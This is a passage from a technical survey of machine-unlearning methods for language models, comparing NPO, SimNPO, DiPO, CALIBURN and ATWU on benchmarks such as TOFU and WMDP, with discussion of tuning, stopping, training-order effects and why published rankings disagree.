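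Fan and colleagues also argue that NPO does too little to unlearn short answers. When they divided the 5% split by answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. They attribute this to the gradient adding up over an answer's tokens, which gives long answers a larger update. In their simplified calculation, the number of steps needed to halve the typical token probability is inversely proportional to the answer's length.

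That calculation assumes that β times the length is small. With β = 0.1 and 50 tokens, the product is 5, and the weight then works in the opposite direction. A total fall of 20 is 2 per token for a 10-token answer but only 0.4 per token for a 50-token one. Long answers fall faster at first, but NPO stops penalising them sooner. The measured gap does not settle this, because both halves easily pass the 0.05 threshold, and beyond that threshold a higher p-value is weak evidence of better forgetting.

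### The SimNPO loss

Simply deleting the reference model from NPO does not work. If its probability is set to zero in the weight formula, the weight becomes a constant, and the method is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed a reward from simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. With |a| standing for the number of tokens in the original answer, the loss is

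SimNPO loss = average of −(2/β) × ln σ(−(β/|a|) × ln π_θ(a | q) − γ)

Like NPO's loss, it stays above zero and falls as the answer becomes less likely. Let p be the answer's typical per-token probability, π_θ(a | q)^(1/|a|). With γ = 0, the factor that multiplies the gradient ascent update is

W′ = (1/|a|) × 2p^β / (1 + p^β)

Length enters this formula twice. Dividing by |a| turns a sum over tokens into an average, so a long answer no longer gets a larger push just because it has more tokens. Using p instead of the whole answer's probability makes the penalty fade according to each token's current probability, regardless of its initial probability.

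Suppose that β = 2.5 and the average token log-probability is −0.1, so that p is about 0.905. The weight is then 0.088 for a 10-token answer and 0.018 for a 50-token one, whereas NPO would start both at 1. As the tokens become less likely, the weights shrink:

| Average token log-probability | Weight, 10 tokens | Weight, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| −1 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| −2 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |

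An answer the model barely knew starts near the bottom of this table, so SimNPO hardly lowers its probability and avoids the overshoot in the earlier example. In Fan and colleagues' runs, SimNPO's weights were larger for short answers during the first two passes and became more even later. NPO's weights started nearly uniform and became less even as training went on.

As in NPO, the constant β sets how quickly the penalty fades, but it has to be larger in SimNPO because an average over tokens is much smaller than a sum. On the 5% split, Fan and colleagues searched β values between 1.5 and 3.5 for SimNPO and between 0.05 and 0.2 for NPO. As β approaches zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by its length. When both were combined with a retain loss, this limiting case had much better forget quality than ordinary gradient ascent, so dividing by length helps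 by itself.

The margin γ delays the fading of the weight. At an average log-probability of −0.1, raising γ from 0 to 2 would roughly double the weight in the example, from 0.088 to 0.170. Fan and colleagues found that a larger γ lowered model utility, and that forget quality approached zero when γ was too large or β too small. They therefore set γ to 0 by default.

Like NPO, SimNPO uses no information about the retrained model, so it penalises an answer that is easy to guess from the retained data as strongly as a memorised answer of the same length and probability.

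### How SimNPO compares with NPO

Fan and colleagues checked their explanation on synthetic data, where they could set length and memorisation separately. Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, generated sequences of states numbered 1 to 10. Retain sequences moved evenly among states 1 to 3, one forget group among 4 to 6, and another among 7 to 9, each with a 20% chance of stepping outside its group. A small GPT-2 model was trained on 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 from each forget group. The researchers then measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities of each move.

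In one experiment, sequences from the 7-to-9 group were 5 states long and all others were 20. To forget the short sequences as thoroughly as the retrained model, NPO had to damage the retain predictions more than SimNPO did. In another, all sequences had 20 states, but the original model never saw the 7-to-9 group. For the same damage to the retain predictions, NPO left a wider gap between the memorised group and the unseen one than SimNPO did. Both results fit the theory, but the three groups barely overlap, whereas facts about different people share much of the same language.

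The main results on TOFU's 5% split are averages over five runs with Llama-2-7B-chat. The last column gives word overlap with the correct answers about the other invented authors.

| | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Refusal training | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
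| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Refusal training clearly failed, but the difference between 0.79 and 0.99 means little, for the same reason as before. The utility scores also understate the damage. SimNPO's 0.58 is close to the original 0.62, but its answers about authors it was supposed to remember lost almost half their overlap with the correct text. The harmonic mean hides this loss partly because some other components, such as the probability of correct answers about real authors, went up.

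SimNPO's advantage over NPO is clearer on the 10% split. Model utility was 0.62 with SimNPO and 0.55 with NPO, and the average probability of correct retain-set answers was 0.76 with SimNPO and 0.46 with NPO. Forget quality was also higher with SimNPO, at 0.45 against 0.29, but this difference again means little.

The two models' sample replies differ in fluency. When asked what Hina Ameen's parents do, both invented a research scientist and a counsellor. The SimNPO model stopped there, but the NPO model went on with "Unterscheidung between different types of professionals can be challenging". Both failed on a question about another author's writing style, repeating the word "running".

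*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026), an independent comparison, also favours SimNPO. It tuned each method separately and used a judge model to score answers to reworded questions. Forgetting was the percentage drop in the worst-case score on the forget set, and damage was the percentage drop on the retain set. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO achieved 48.0% forgetting with 5.0% damage, and SimNPO achieved 69.3% with 6.5%. On ten real people from RWKU with the small model Phi-3-Mini, NPO achieved 47.6% forgetting with 39.1% damage, and SimNPO achieved 51.8% with 29.7%. These results come from single runs, but the scores measure whether the fact can still be recovered, which forget quality does not measure directly.

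### A preference between distributions

SimNPO changes how strongly each example is penalised, but like NPO, it has no preferred answer. *Distribution Preference Optimization* proposes DiPO, which supplies a preference without needing written replacement answers. It compares two versions of the model's own next-token distribution at each position in the original answer.

DiPO first selects the tokens with the highest logits, at least 5% of the vocabulary. For Llama-2 that is about 1,600 tokens, so the selection normally includes plausible alternatives as well as the original token. It then multiplies the selected logits by 1 + α to get a sharpened distribution and by 1 − α to get a flattened one. Here is an example with α = 0.5, invented logits of 10, 8 and 6, and the rest of the vocabulary ignored:

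| Next word | Current model | Sharpened | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "English" | 0.867 | 0.950 | 0.665 |
| "Mandarin" | 0.117 | 0.047 | 0.245 |
| "French" | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.090 |

On the forget set, DiPO prefers the flattened version. Write D(π, π_θ) for the KL divergence between a target distribution π and the model, summed over the positions in the answer, and let

G(π_θ) = D(sharpened, π_θ) − D(flattened, π_θ)

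G grows as the model moves towards the flattened version and away from the sharpened one. The loss is

DiPO forget loss = −ln σ(β × [G(π_θ) − G(π_ref)])

The retain loss has the same form with the two distributions swapped, so the model becomes more confident in what it should keep. In the example, even the flattened version ranks "English" first. Forgetting can go further than that because DiPO keeps recalculating both versions from the current model during training.

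This addresses NPO's failure to specify what the model should say instead. The loss still includes the reference model, and the method flattens the distribution at ordinary words as well as at names and facts.

With Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU's 10% split, averaged over five random seeds, the results were:

| | Forget quality, best pass | Forget quality, last pass | Model utility, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
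| NPO with retain loss | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| DiPO | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The gap at the best pass is not very informative, but DiPO also held its score to the end of training. The DiPO paper does not compare the method directly with SimNPO. Fan and colleagues reported a forget quality of 0.45 and a utility of 0.62 for SimNPO on the same model and split, so DiPO may forget somewhat better and retain somewhat less. Differences in tuning make this comparison uncertain, since NPO's forget quality also differs between the two papers.

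DiPO's advantage comes from combining its two losses. When the researchers replaced its retain loss with ordinary cross-entropy, utility rose to 0.65, but forget quality on the 10% split fell to 3 × 10⁻⁵, far below NPO with the same retain loss. One of the replies they present as a success is also doubtful. Asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the DiPO model said that her newest works are in Chinese, "unlike her earlier works written in English", which still reveals the original fact.

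### A separate weight for each token

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) points out that NPO and SimNPO are both weighted forms of gradient ascent. Their weights apply to whole answers, so in "typically writes her books in English", the word "books" gets the same weight as "English". Penalising ordinary words removes little knowledge and can damage the model's language. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) therefore restricts updates to the tokens whose predictions depend most on the targeted knowledge.

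CALIBURN, a method from Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first released as CATNIP, uses the model's current confidence in each token. It is designed for developers who have no retain data, and it replaces NPO's fixed reference probability with 1 − p, where p is the current probability of the token:

CALIBURN loss = average over tokens of −ln(1 − σ(β × ln(p / (1 − p̂))))

The hat on p̂ means that training treats this value as a constant when computing the gradient. The resulting weight on each token's gradient ascent update, before dividing by the answer's length, is

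β × p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

With β = 2, the weight is 1.98 for a token with probability 0.9, 1 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.02 for a token with probability 0.1. Each token's penalty becomes small once that token is unlikely, even if the rest of the answer is still likely.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods without any retain data. They used Zephyr-7B for WMDP's biosecurity questions, where random guessing would get 25% right. For the Harry Potter books, they used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and based the score on overlap with correct answers. MMLU measures general knowledge.

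| | WMDP accuracy | MMLU | Harry Potter score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.70 | 58.10 | 39.99 | 60.45 |
| NPO | 62.69 | 56.88 | 25.21 | 54.79 |
| SimNPO | 27.10 | 47.37 | 6.87 | 51.84 |
| CALIBURN | 28.36 | 51.37 | 2.29 | 52.17 |

NPO barely changed the biosecurity score. CALIBURN and SimNPO removed about the same amount of biosecurity knowledge, but CALIBURN left the general knowledge score 4 points higher. On Harry Potter, CALIBURN removed more than SimNPO with almost the same loss of general knowledge. Retain data still helps a great deal. With a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained text, CALIBURN's MMLU score after Harry Potter unlearning was 59.48.

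A further experiment used only 132 short question-and-answer pairs about Harry Potter. CALIBURN reduced the knowledge score from 39.99 to 0.74. Replacing 1 − p̂ with NPO's fixed reference model raised the score to 21.16, and using one weight for the whole answer raised it to 35.04. Both parts of CALIBURN therefore help lower the score, and the token-level loss has the larger effect. But retraining would not produce a score near zero. On MUSE's Harry Potter questions, a different model retrained without the books scored 28.90.

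Confidence is also a poor guide to which tokens contain the knowledge. In the earlier example of "Historical Fiction", the model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.6 and then "Fiction" 0.9. With β = 2, CALIBURN's weights are 1.38 and 1.98, so it penalises "Fiction" more, although that word is easy to predict once "Historical" is known.

Yüce and colleagues measured this problem using labels that mark which TOFU tokens carry the targeted facts. They scored each way of ranking tokens from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning chance. Ranking by probability scored 33. CALIBURN was not tested, but its weight rises with a token's probability, so it ranks tokens in the same order. Ranking by entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, scored about 67. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* bases its weights on entropy.

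Yüce and colleagues' own method, ATWU, learns the ranking during unlearning. A small scorer reads the model's hidden state at each token and gives the token a score g between 0 and 1. It learns to select tokens that the model can forget without raising the retain loss, so unlike CALIBURN it needs retain data. Training alternates between the scorer and the model, and extra terms push the scores towards 0 or 1 and limit how many tokens it selects. Each token's forget loss is

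g × p^(βg) × ln p

For a fully selected token (g = 1), this loss is lowest at p = e^(−1/β), or 0.135 if β = 0.5. Unlike the NPO and SimNPO losses, it does not reward pushing the probability any lower. ATWU's ranking scored 75.

To separate the choice of tokens from the shape of the penalty, Yüce and colleagues tested them in combination on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The figures below are forgetting minus damage, in percentage points:

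| Tokens penalised | Gradient ascent | Penalty that fades for each token |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | – | 41.5 |
| Tokens chosen by the labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |
| Tokens weighted by ATWU's scores | 27.2 | 58.5 |

The figure for all tokens comes from weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes as putting less emphasis on data the model has already forgotten. WGA did slightly better than gradient ascent with perfect labels, so knowing the right tokens is of limited use unless the penalty shrinks as the model forgets. When it does shrink, adding the labels more than doubles the result. ATWU's full loss, which also puts the score in the exponent, reached 78.1.

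ATWU's token scores also improved the older losses on RWKU, raising NPO from 8.5 to 18.9 and SimNPO from 22.1 to 37.8. Both remained below WGA, which reached 51.9 without learned token scores.

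## Choosing the retain weight, the training length and the stopping point

Whichever loss a developer chooses, the result depends on the form and weight of the retain loss, the learning rate, the number of passes over the forget set and the constant β. These settings determine whether the model forgets too little, comes close to the retrained model or produces gibberish.

### The retain loss and its weight

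Developers mostly use one of two retain losses. Cross-entropy trains the model on the correct retain-set answers. A KL penalty grows as the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set move away from the original model's.

If the original model gives a correct next word a probability of 0.6, the KL penalty starts at zero and acts only once the probabilities drift from the original's. Cross-entropy starts at 0.51 and pushes the word's probability towards 1, so the model keeps learning from the retain set during unlearning. This can repair damage, but it can also change predictions that unlearning was not meant to change. A KL penalty preserves the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes, and also requires running the frozen original on the retain data.

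The TOFU results of Zhang and colleagues support using cross-entropy as the retain loss, since the only method that succeeded on the 10% split used it. But TOFU's retain set is exactly the data the model should keep, and developers of large models rarely have a complete set of such data.

They then varied the weight of this retain loss from 0 to 5. Model utility rose throughout. Forget quality also rose between 0 and 2, which surprised them, but it was lower at 5. The rise fits their view that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes facts. They think that above a weight of 2, the NPO loss becomes too small a part of the total. Because AdamW rescales each update, only the proportions of the two losses matter. If their gradients were equally large, raising the weight from 2 to 5 would cut the NPO loss's share of the update from a third to a sixth.

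Larger forget sets needed a higher retain weight, with 5 used to forget 50% of TOFU and 12 to forget 90%. One likely reason is that larger sets take more updates, and every update can damage other answers. With batches of 32 and ten passes, forgetting 10% takes about 125 updates, forgetting 50% about 625 and forgetting 90% about 1,125.

The retain loss also needs enough relevant data. Gao and colleagues made a model forget science questions one subject at a time, while shrinking a retain set of about 5,000 other science questions. Two methods began to lose accuracy on retained questions at 1,000 examples, and every method lost a lot at 250. Replacing the missing questions with commonsense questions helped little. Accuracy dropped sharply for every method once 90% of the retain set was off-topic, which left about 500 relevant examples.

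### A documented starting point

For Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, Zhang and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, batches of 32 and ten passes over the forget set. The learning rate climbs linearly during the first pass and then declines linearly. For IdkDPO they set β to 0.1. Fan and colleagues kept the same learning rate and number of passes on the 10% split and searched these ranges for the rest:

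| | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.05 to 0.2 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Retain weight | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

SimNPO can use a much smaller retain weight because it divides the forget loss by the answer's length, which shrinks its gradient. The ranges do not apply to other tasks. To remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the same researchers trained for 125 steps with a retain weight of 5 and learning rates between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶.

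After too little training, the original answers are still likely, forget quality is very low and utility has hardly changed. The replies may state the old fact in new words. Too much training lowers accuracy on retained questions and fills the replies with repetition and stray words.

The same training run can leave one answer in place and degrade another. When asked whether an invented author was working on any new books, Fan and colleagues' NPO model replied that the details were not currently available, as the original answer did. When asked for another author's full name, it replied that the name was not disclosed, added the German word "Hinweis", and repeated itself. More training might have removed the first answer but would probably have made the repetition worse.

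### When to stop

Gradient ascent has to stop before the model collapses, but the right moment is hard to find. On TOFU's 1% split, a ten-pass run lasts only about a dozen updates and forget quality peaked at the sixth, so stopping even a few updates late makes the result much worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping time varied from case to case without any clear pattern. The training loss keeps falling on both sides of the peak, so the peak can only be found by comparing the model with a retrained one.

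Choosing when to stop is less risky with NPO. Its forget quality levelled off after several passes, so stopping one pass early or late made little difference. The declining learning rate probably contributes to this plateau, but gradient ascent used the same schedule and still collapsed. In the DiPO experiments, however, NPO had declined by the last pass.

### Tuning without a retrained model

Forget quality is measured by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. A team that had such a model would not need unlearning, so in practice teams cannot tune on forget quality. They can use measurements that need only the original model and some test questions. On the forget set, they can track the probability of the original answers and their paraphrases, and have a judge model check that the replies make sense. On other material, they can track accuracy.

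If the target is a capability, accuracy close to chance is a natural goal. In Fan and colleagues' biosecurity runs, NPO and SimNPO both reduced accuracy to 26%, where chance is 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 59% to 44% under NPO and to 48% under SimNPO. RMU, which disrupts internal activations, only reduced biosecurity accuracy to 32% but kept MMLU at 57%. The best choice of the three depends on how much general knowledge the team is willing to lose.

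Facts about people have no chance level to use as a stopping target, and minimising the probability of the old answers makes them less likely than they would be under a retrained model. The KL divergence between the unlearned and original models on the forget set is a more useful signal. It levelled off under NPO but not under gradient ascent. Because the right level depends on the model and the data, whether the divergence levels off is more informative than its value.

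A team could also test settings on invented facts. It would teach the facts to a copy of its model, train a second copy without the forget set, which takes little compute at that scale, and use the best settings for the real deletion. This assumes that models forget newly taught facts in the same way as older ones. The size of the search also matters (OpenUnlearning allows each method 27 trials), and the choice of settings affects how deeply a run erases knowledge from the model's internal layers.

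### The order of earlier training

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* gives strong reasons to doubt that assumption. It concerns methods that use only forget-set gradients, such as gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO without a retain loss. Its theorem covers linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with different weights. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same k forget-set examples, with inputs X, targets y and step size η:

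θ ← θ + (2η/k) × Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y. The difference Δ between their weights after t steps is therefore

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) × XᵀX)ᵗ × Δ₀

Each step multiplies the part of the difference between the two models that affects forget-set predictions by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.1, that part grows 117-fold in 50 steps. Once the models are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

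The paper's experiments with language models vary the training order without changing the retrained model. The researchers fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, answering TOFU's questions about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or last, while the other stages kept their order. Without the refusals, the training sequence is the same in all four cases, so the retrained model is too.

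The table below shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after one pass of unlearning. The middle columns show how far the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rewordings fell. In the last column, 1 means that the likelihood of TOFU answers did not change.

| Position of the forget set | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO | TOFU score after NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 2.18 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
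| Second | 7.20 | 2.21 | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| Third | 8.22 | 3.45 | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| Last | 2.92 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. The researchers call this the recency effect. For the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order in which they had learned the data.

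Versions with almost identical initial predictions still diverged, so measuring the model beforehand does not solve the problem. The divergence persisted at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the highest rate, the small Qwen model that had learned the refusals last was the slowest to forget them and lost the most utility.

In TOFU experiments, the model normally unlearns the fictitious authors straight after learning about them, as in the last row of the table. Settings tuned on TOFU may therefore be too strong for facts that a model learned before other training.

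The order of training also affected whether the model forgot one wording or several. For each of 40 unsafe prompts, the researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B a refusal and two differently worded compliant replies, in all six possible orders. They then applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant replies. The other compliant reply also became less likely, but only in the two orders where the targeted one had been taught first. In the other four, only the targeted reply became less likely, so testing that wording alone would have made the unlearning look successful. The experiment is small and covers a single method, but it is a good reason to test paraphrases on every model, even with settings that worked on another.

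None of these runs used a retain loss, and the theorem does not cover methods that do. A retain loss adds information about what the model should still know, which may make the outcome less dependent on history, but the paper does not test this.

### Repeated deletion requests

Each unlearning run changes the model that the next one starts from. *ICCU* (2026), which studies successive deletions, notes that developers collect deletion requests and process them in periodic rounds. It argues that the model's final behaviour should not depend on the order of the requests, and that a new deletion should not undo an earlier one.

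A method that works for one unlearning request can fail after several. When Gao and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors, accuracy on questions about real authors was still 86%. After a second request, covering ten authors, it fell to zero. *FIT to Forget* reports a rapid decline in performance on Llama-3-8B after 25 requests, although a single removal did little harm.

Relabelling declined more slowly, losing about 20% on the CommonsenseQA test and 30% on OpenbookQA after Gao and colleagues had removed four science subjects in turn. When they combined the four subjects into two requests, relabelling scored 75.0% and 75.6% on the two tests, within 5 points of their own method, which barely changed the original model's scores. This suggests that fewer, larger rounds do less damage, though they did not design the experiment to test that.

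A model can also relearn deleted text during later deletion requests. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) split Harry Potter text into three successive requests for GPT-2 and found that gradient ascent with a KL penalty tended to restore what it had already removed.

NPO with a retain loss can instead unlearn too strongly. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a model forget five parts of TOFU in turn. The model already gave the later parts much lower probability before it was trained to forget them, so unlearning them at full strength was excessive. For a similar level of forgetting, unlearning these later parts in sequence reduced utility more than unlearning each one separately from the original model.

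NPO's weight formula suggests one cause. If each request uses the current model as its reference, every answer starts with a weight of 1, even if earlier requests have made it less likely. With the original model as the reference and β = 0.1, an answer whose log-probability had fallen by 10 would start at 0.54. SimNPO avoids the problem because its weight depends on the current probability. This may help explain why SimNPO forgot more and retained more than NPO when Fan and colleagues made successive requests to forget news articles.

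*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* protects earlier deletions directly. For each layer of the network, the method stores the main directions of the inputs that past forget sets produced, as the columns of a matrix V. It then replaces each new gradient G with

G × (I − VVᵀ)

A weight change along this projected gradient does not alter the layer's output for inputs in the stored directions. The method also projects the retain gradient, because it could otherwise restore deleted answers. On TOFU and RWKU, the method preserved more utility than the same losses without the projection, and forgetting was no weaker. Wuerkaixi and colleagues' remedy, which unlearns partly forgotten data less strongly, kept over 95% of utility in their own tests, but in this comparison it did not maintain both forgetting and utility. The projection does not cover paraphrases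 of deleted facts, so the model's answers to them can still drift as requests accumulate.

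## How well the methods score, and why the rankings disagree

Dorna and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods, testing eight of them on TOFU's 10% split. They used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and allowed each method 27 tuning trials. SimNPO came first, and AltPO, which two members of the team had helped to develop, came far behind.

### One ranking and its three parts

The overall score is the harmonic mean of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

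- **Memorisation** measures how little of the forget set the model can still reproduce, so a higher score means more forgetting.
- **Privacy** measures how closely the model matches the retrained one under membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training set.
- **Utility** combines TOFU's model utility with a check that replies about the forgotten authors are not gibberish. It is relative to the original model.

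| | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
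| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

UNDIAL, the one method here that is new, trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the logits of the original answer's tokens.

The retrained model gets only 0.58 because its memorisation score is 0.31. It was never trained on the forgotten authors, but it can still predict many words of an answer from the question and the preceding words. A method that reproduced the retrained model would also get 0.58, so SimNPO's 0.53, which looks low, is only 0.05 below the target.

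AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO all scored badly on privacy because they forgot more than matching a retrained model requires. In the simplest attack, an attacker takes one answer from the forget set and a similar answer that no model has trained on, and guesses that the one with the lower loss was in the training set. The AUC is the share of such pairs that the attacker gets right. It is close to 1 for the original model and should be about 0.5 for a retrained one. If unlearning raises the loss on the forget set far above the loss on unseen text, the AUC falls towards 0, and an attacker can almost always be right by reversing every guess.

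Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, reuse this scoring scheme and write the score for one attack as

privacy = 1 − |AUC − AUC_retrained| / AUC_retrained

with a floor at zero. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.45 gets 0.9, and one with an AUC of 0.03 gets 0.06.

NPO and IdkNLL both score 0.15 overall, NPO because it made the model forget too much and IdkNLL because it made the model forget almost nothing. IdkNLL's memorisation score of 0.08 pulled its harmonic mean down.

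The tuning rule helped produce these results. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility. They left out privacy because computing it requires a retrained model, which a developer would not have. As long as utility holds up, more forgetting always scores higher under this rule, so it tends to select runs that forget too much. SimNPO avoided this because none of its trial runs combined much more forgetting with high utility. Its first place is therefore partly luck, although a method that is hard to make forget too much has an advantage when nobody can measure the excess.

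Dropping privacy from the final score nearly reverses the ranking. Gradient ascent with a retain loss moves from last to first (0.87), followed by AltPO (0.76), IdkDPO (0.71) and NPO (0.69), and SimNPO falls to sixth (0.49). The retrained model is the standard for perfect unlearning, but its memorisation and utility would combine to only 0.47, below six of the eight methods, so the score without privacy is a poor guide to unlearning.

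### The same methods in a different order

Lee and colleagues tested the same eight methods on the same split and model. They were developing a metric, and none of the methods was theirs. AltPO scored highest at 0.784, ahead of NPO (0.752), SimNPO (0.733) and IdkDPO (0.720), while IdkNLL scored 0.000.

Both teams took the harmonic mean of memorisation, privacy and utility, so the aggregation formula cannot explain the reversal. They differed in how they picked each method's best run. Lee and colleagues used the full score, including privacy, to choose among 150 runs in all.

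The published figures are enough to check how much this matters. Removing the privacy part from each overall score leaves the harmonic mean of the other two parts, which is what Dorna and colleagues tuned for.

| | Memorisation and utility, Dorna and colleagues | Memorisation and utility, Lee and colleagues | Privacy, Dorna and colleagues | Privacy, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
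| IdkDPO | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| SimNPO | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

For AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO, the two teams' runs score about the same when privacy is left out. A selection rule that ignores privacy can therefore easily pick a run with very poor privacy over one with good privacy. AltPO's privacy score rose by 0.89, while its score on the rest fell by 0.04. The selection rule plausibly explains most of the rise of these three methods.

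It does not explain the gap in SimNPO's scores. The two teams searched almost the same SimNPO settings, and under their own selection rule, Dorna and colleagues would have chosen a run scoring 0.70 over the one they chose, which scored 0.49. Something else must differ in how the teams trained or measured the models. Dorna and colleagues reworded TOFU's questions for their evaluation, which may be the cause, but the figures are not enough to tell. The teams' memorisation scales also seem to differ. Six of Lee and colleagues' methods scored above 0.58, the most that a perfect copy of the retrained model could get on Dorna and colleagues' scale.

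The order below first place also changes easily. Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score measures how far knowledge has been erased from a model's internal layers. When they added it to the privacy part, SimNPO overtook NPO by 0.722 to 0.710.

Lee and colleagues' figures indicate what each method can achieve if someone with access to a retrained model picks the run, while Dorna and colleagues' figures are closer to what a developer without such a model would get. For AltPO, the difference between 0.784 and 0.15 is so large that the choice of run seems to matter more than the choice of method.

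### Testing the metrics

The memorisation score combines four metrics, which Dorna and colleagues selected by first testing the metrics themselves. One of them is extraction strength. For an answer of |a| tokens, it is

extraction strength = 1 − k / |a|

where k is the smallest number of the answer's opening tokens that the model must see before it completes the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 6 tokens of a 10-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.4. A related metric, exact memorisation, is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true tokens before them.

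The first test, faithfulness, measures how well a metric distinguishes models trained on the facts in the forget set from models that were not. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on these facts, presented in the original wording, in paraphrase or as biographies. They trained another 30 without the facts, some of them on wrong answers or celebrity biographies instead. Faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher on the metric than a randomly chosen model from the second.

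The second test, robustness, starts with about 400 unlearned models and keeps those that qualify as unlearned under the metric and retain at least 80% of their utility. The researchers then store the weights at lower precision or briefly train the model on the forget set again, and measure how the metric changes. A metric loses points if its value rises at lower precision, or if it rises faster with the extra training than it does for a retrained model, because either result suggests that the model still had knowledge the metric didn't detect.

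Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with a stricter formula that also penalises unexplained falls.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall | Overall in Lee and colleagues' retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
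| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Membership inference attacks | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.48 to 0.57 | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.68 to 0.77 |

Extraction strength was the best of these metrics both times. In the retest, Lee and colleagues' own metric, which uses the model's internal activations, did better, scoring 0.95.

Forget quality, the score that most TOFU papers report, is based on the truth ratio. The truth ratio separates the two groups of models better than any other metric in the table, but it changes quickly when the model trains on the forget set again. A good forget quality score is therefore decent evidence of how the model behaves now, but only weakly indicates what it could recover.

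These tests have a gap that matters for preference optimisation, because no model in the faithfulness test had learned a fact and then learned to hide it. The models had either learned the facts normally or never seen them. Extraction strength also measures only recall of the original wording, so an NPO model could have a low extraction strength and still state the forgotten fact in a paraphrase. All the tests used TOFU and a model with 1 billion parameters.

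### How much a forget-quality score can vary

Papers also report different scores for the same method on the same test. For NPO on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B-chat, Mekala and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.68, while Fan and colleagues report 0.29. The DiPO paper reports 0.45 at the best training pass and 0.17 at the last one.

The spread looks alarming, but p-values exaggerate small differences in this range. Working backwards through the formula for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test turns each score into the largest gap between the two models' distributions of truth ratios:

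| Forget quality | Approximate largest gap |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.17 | 0.08 |

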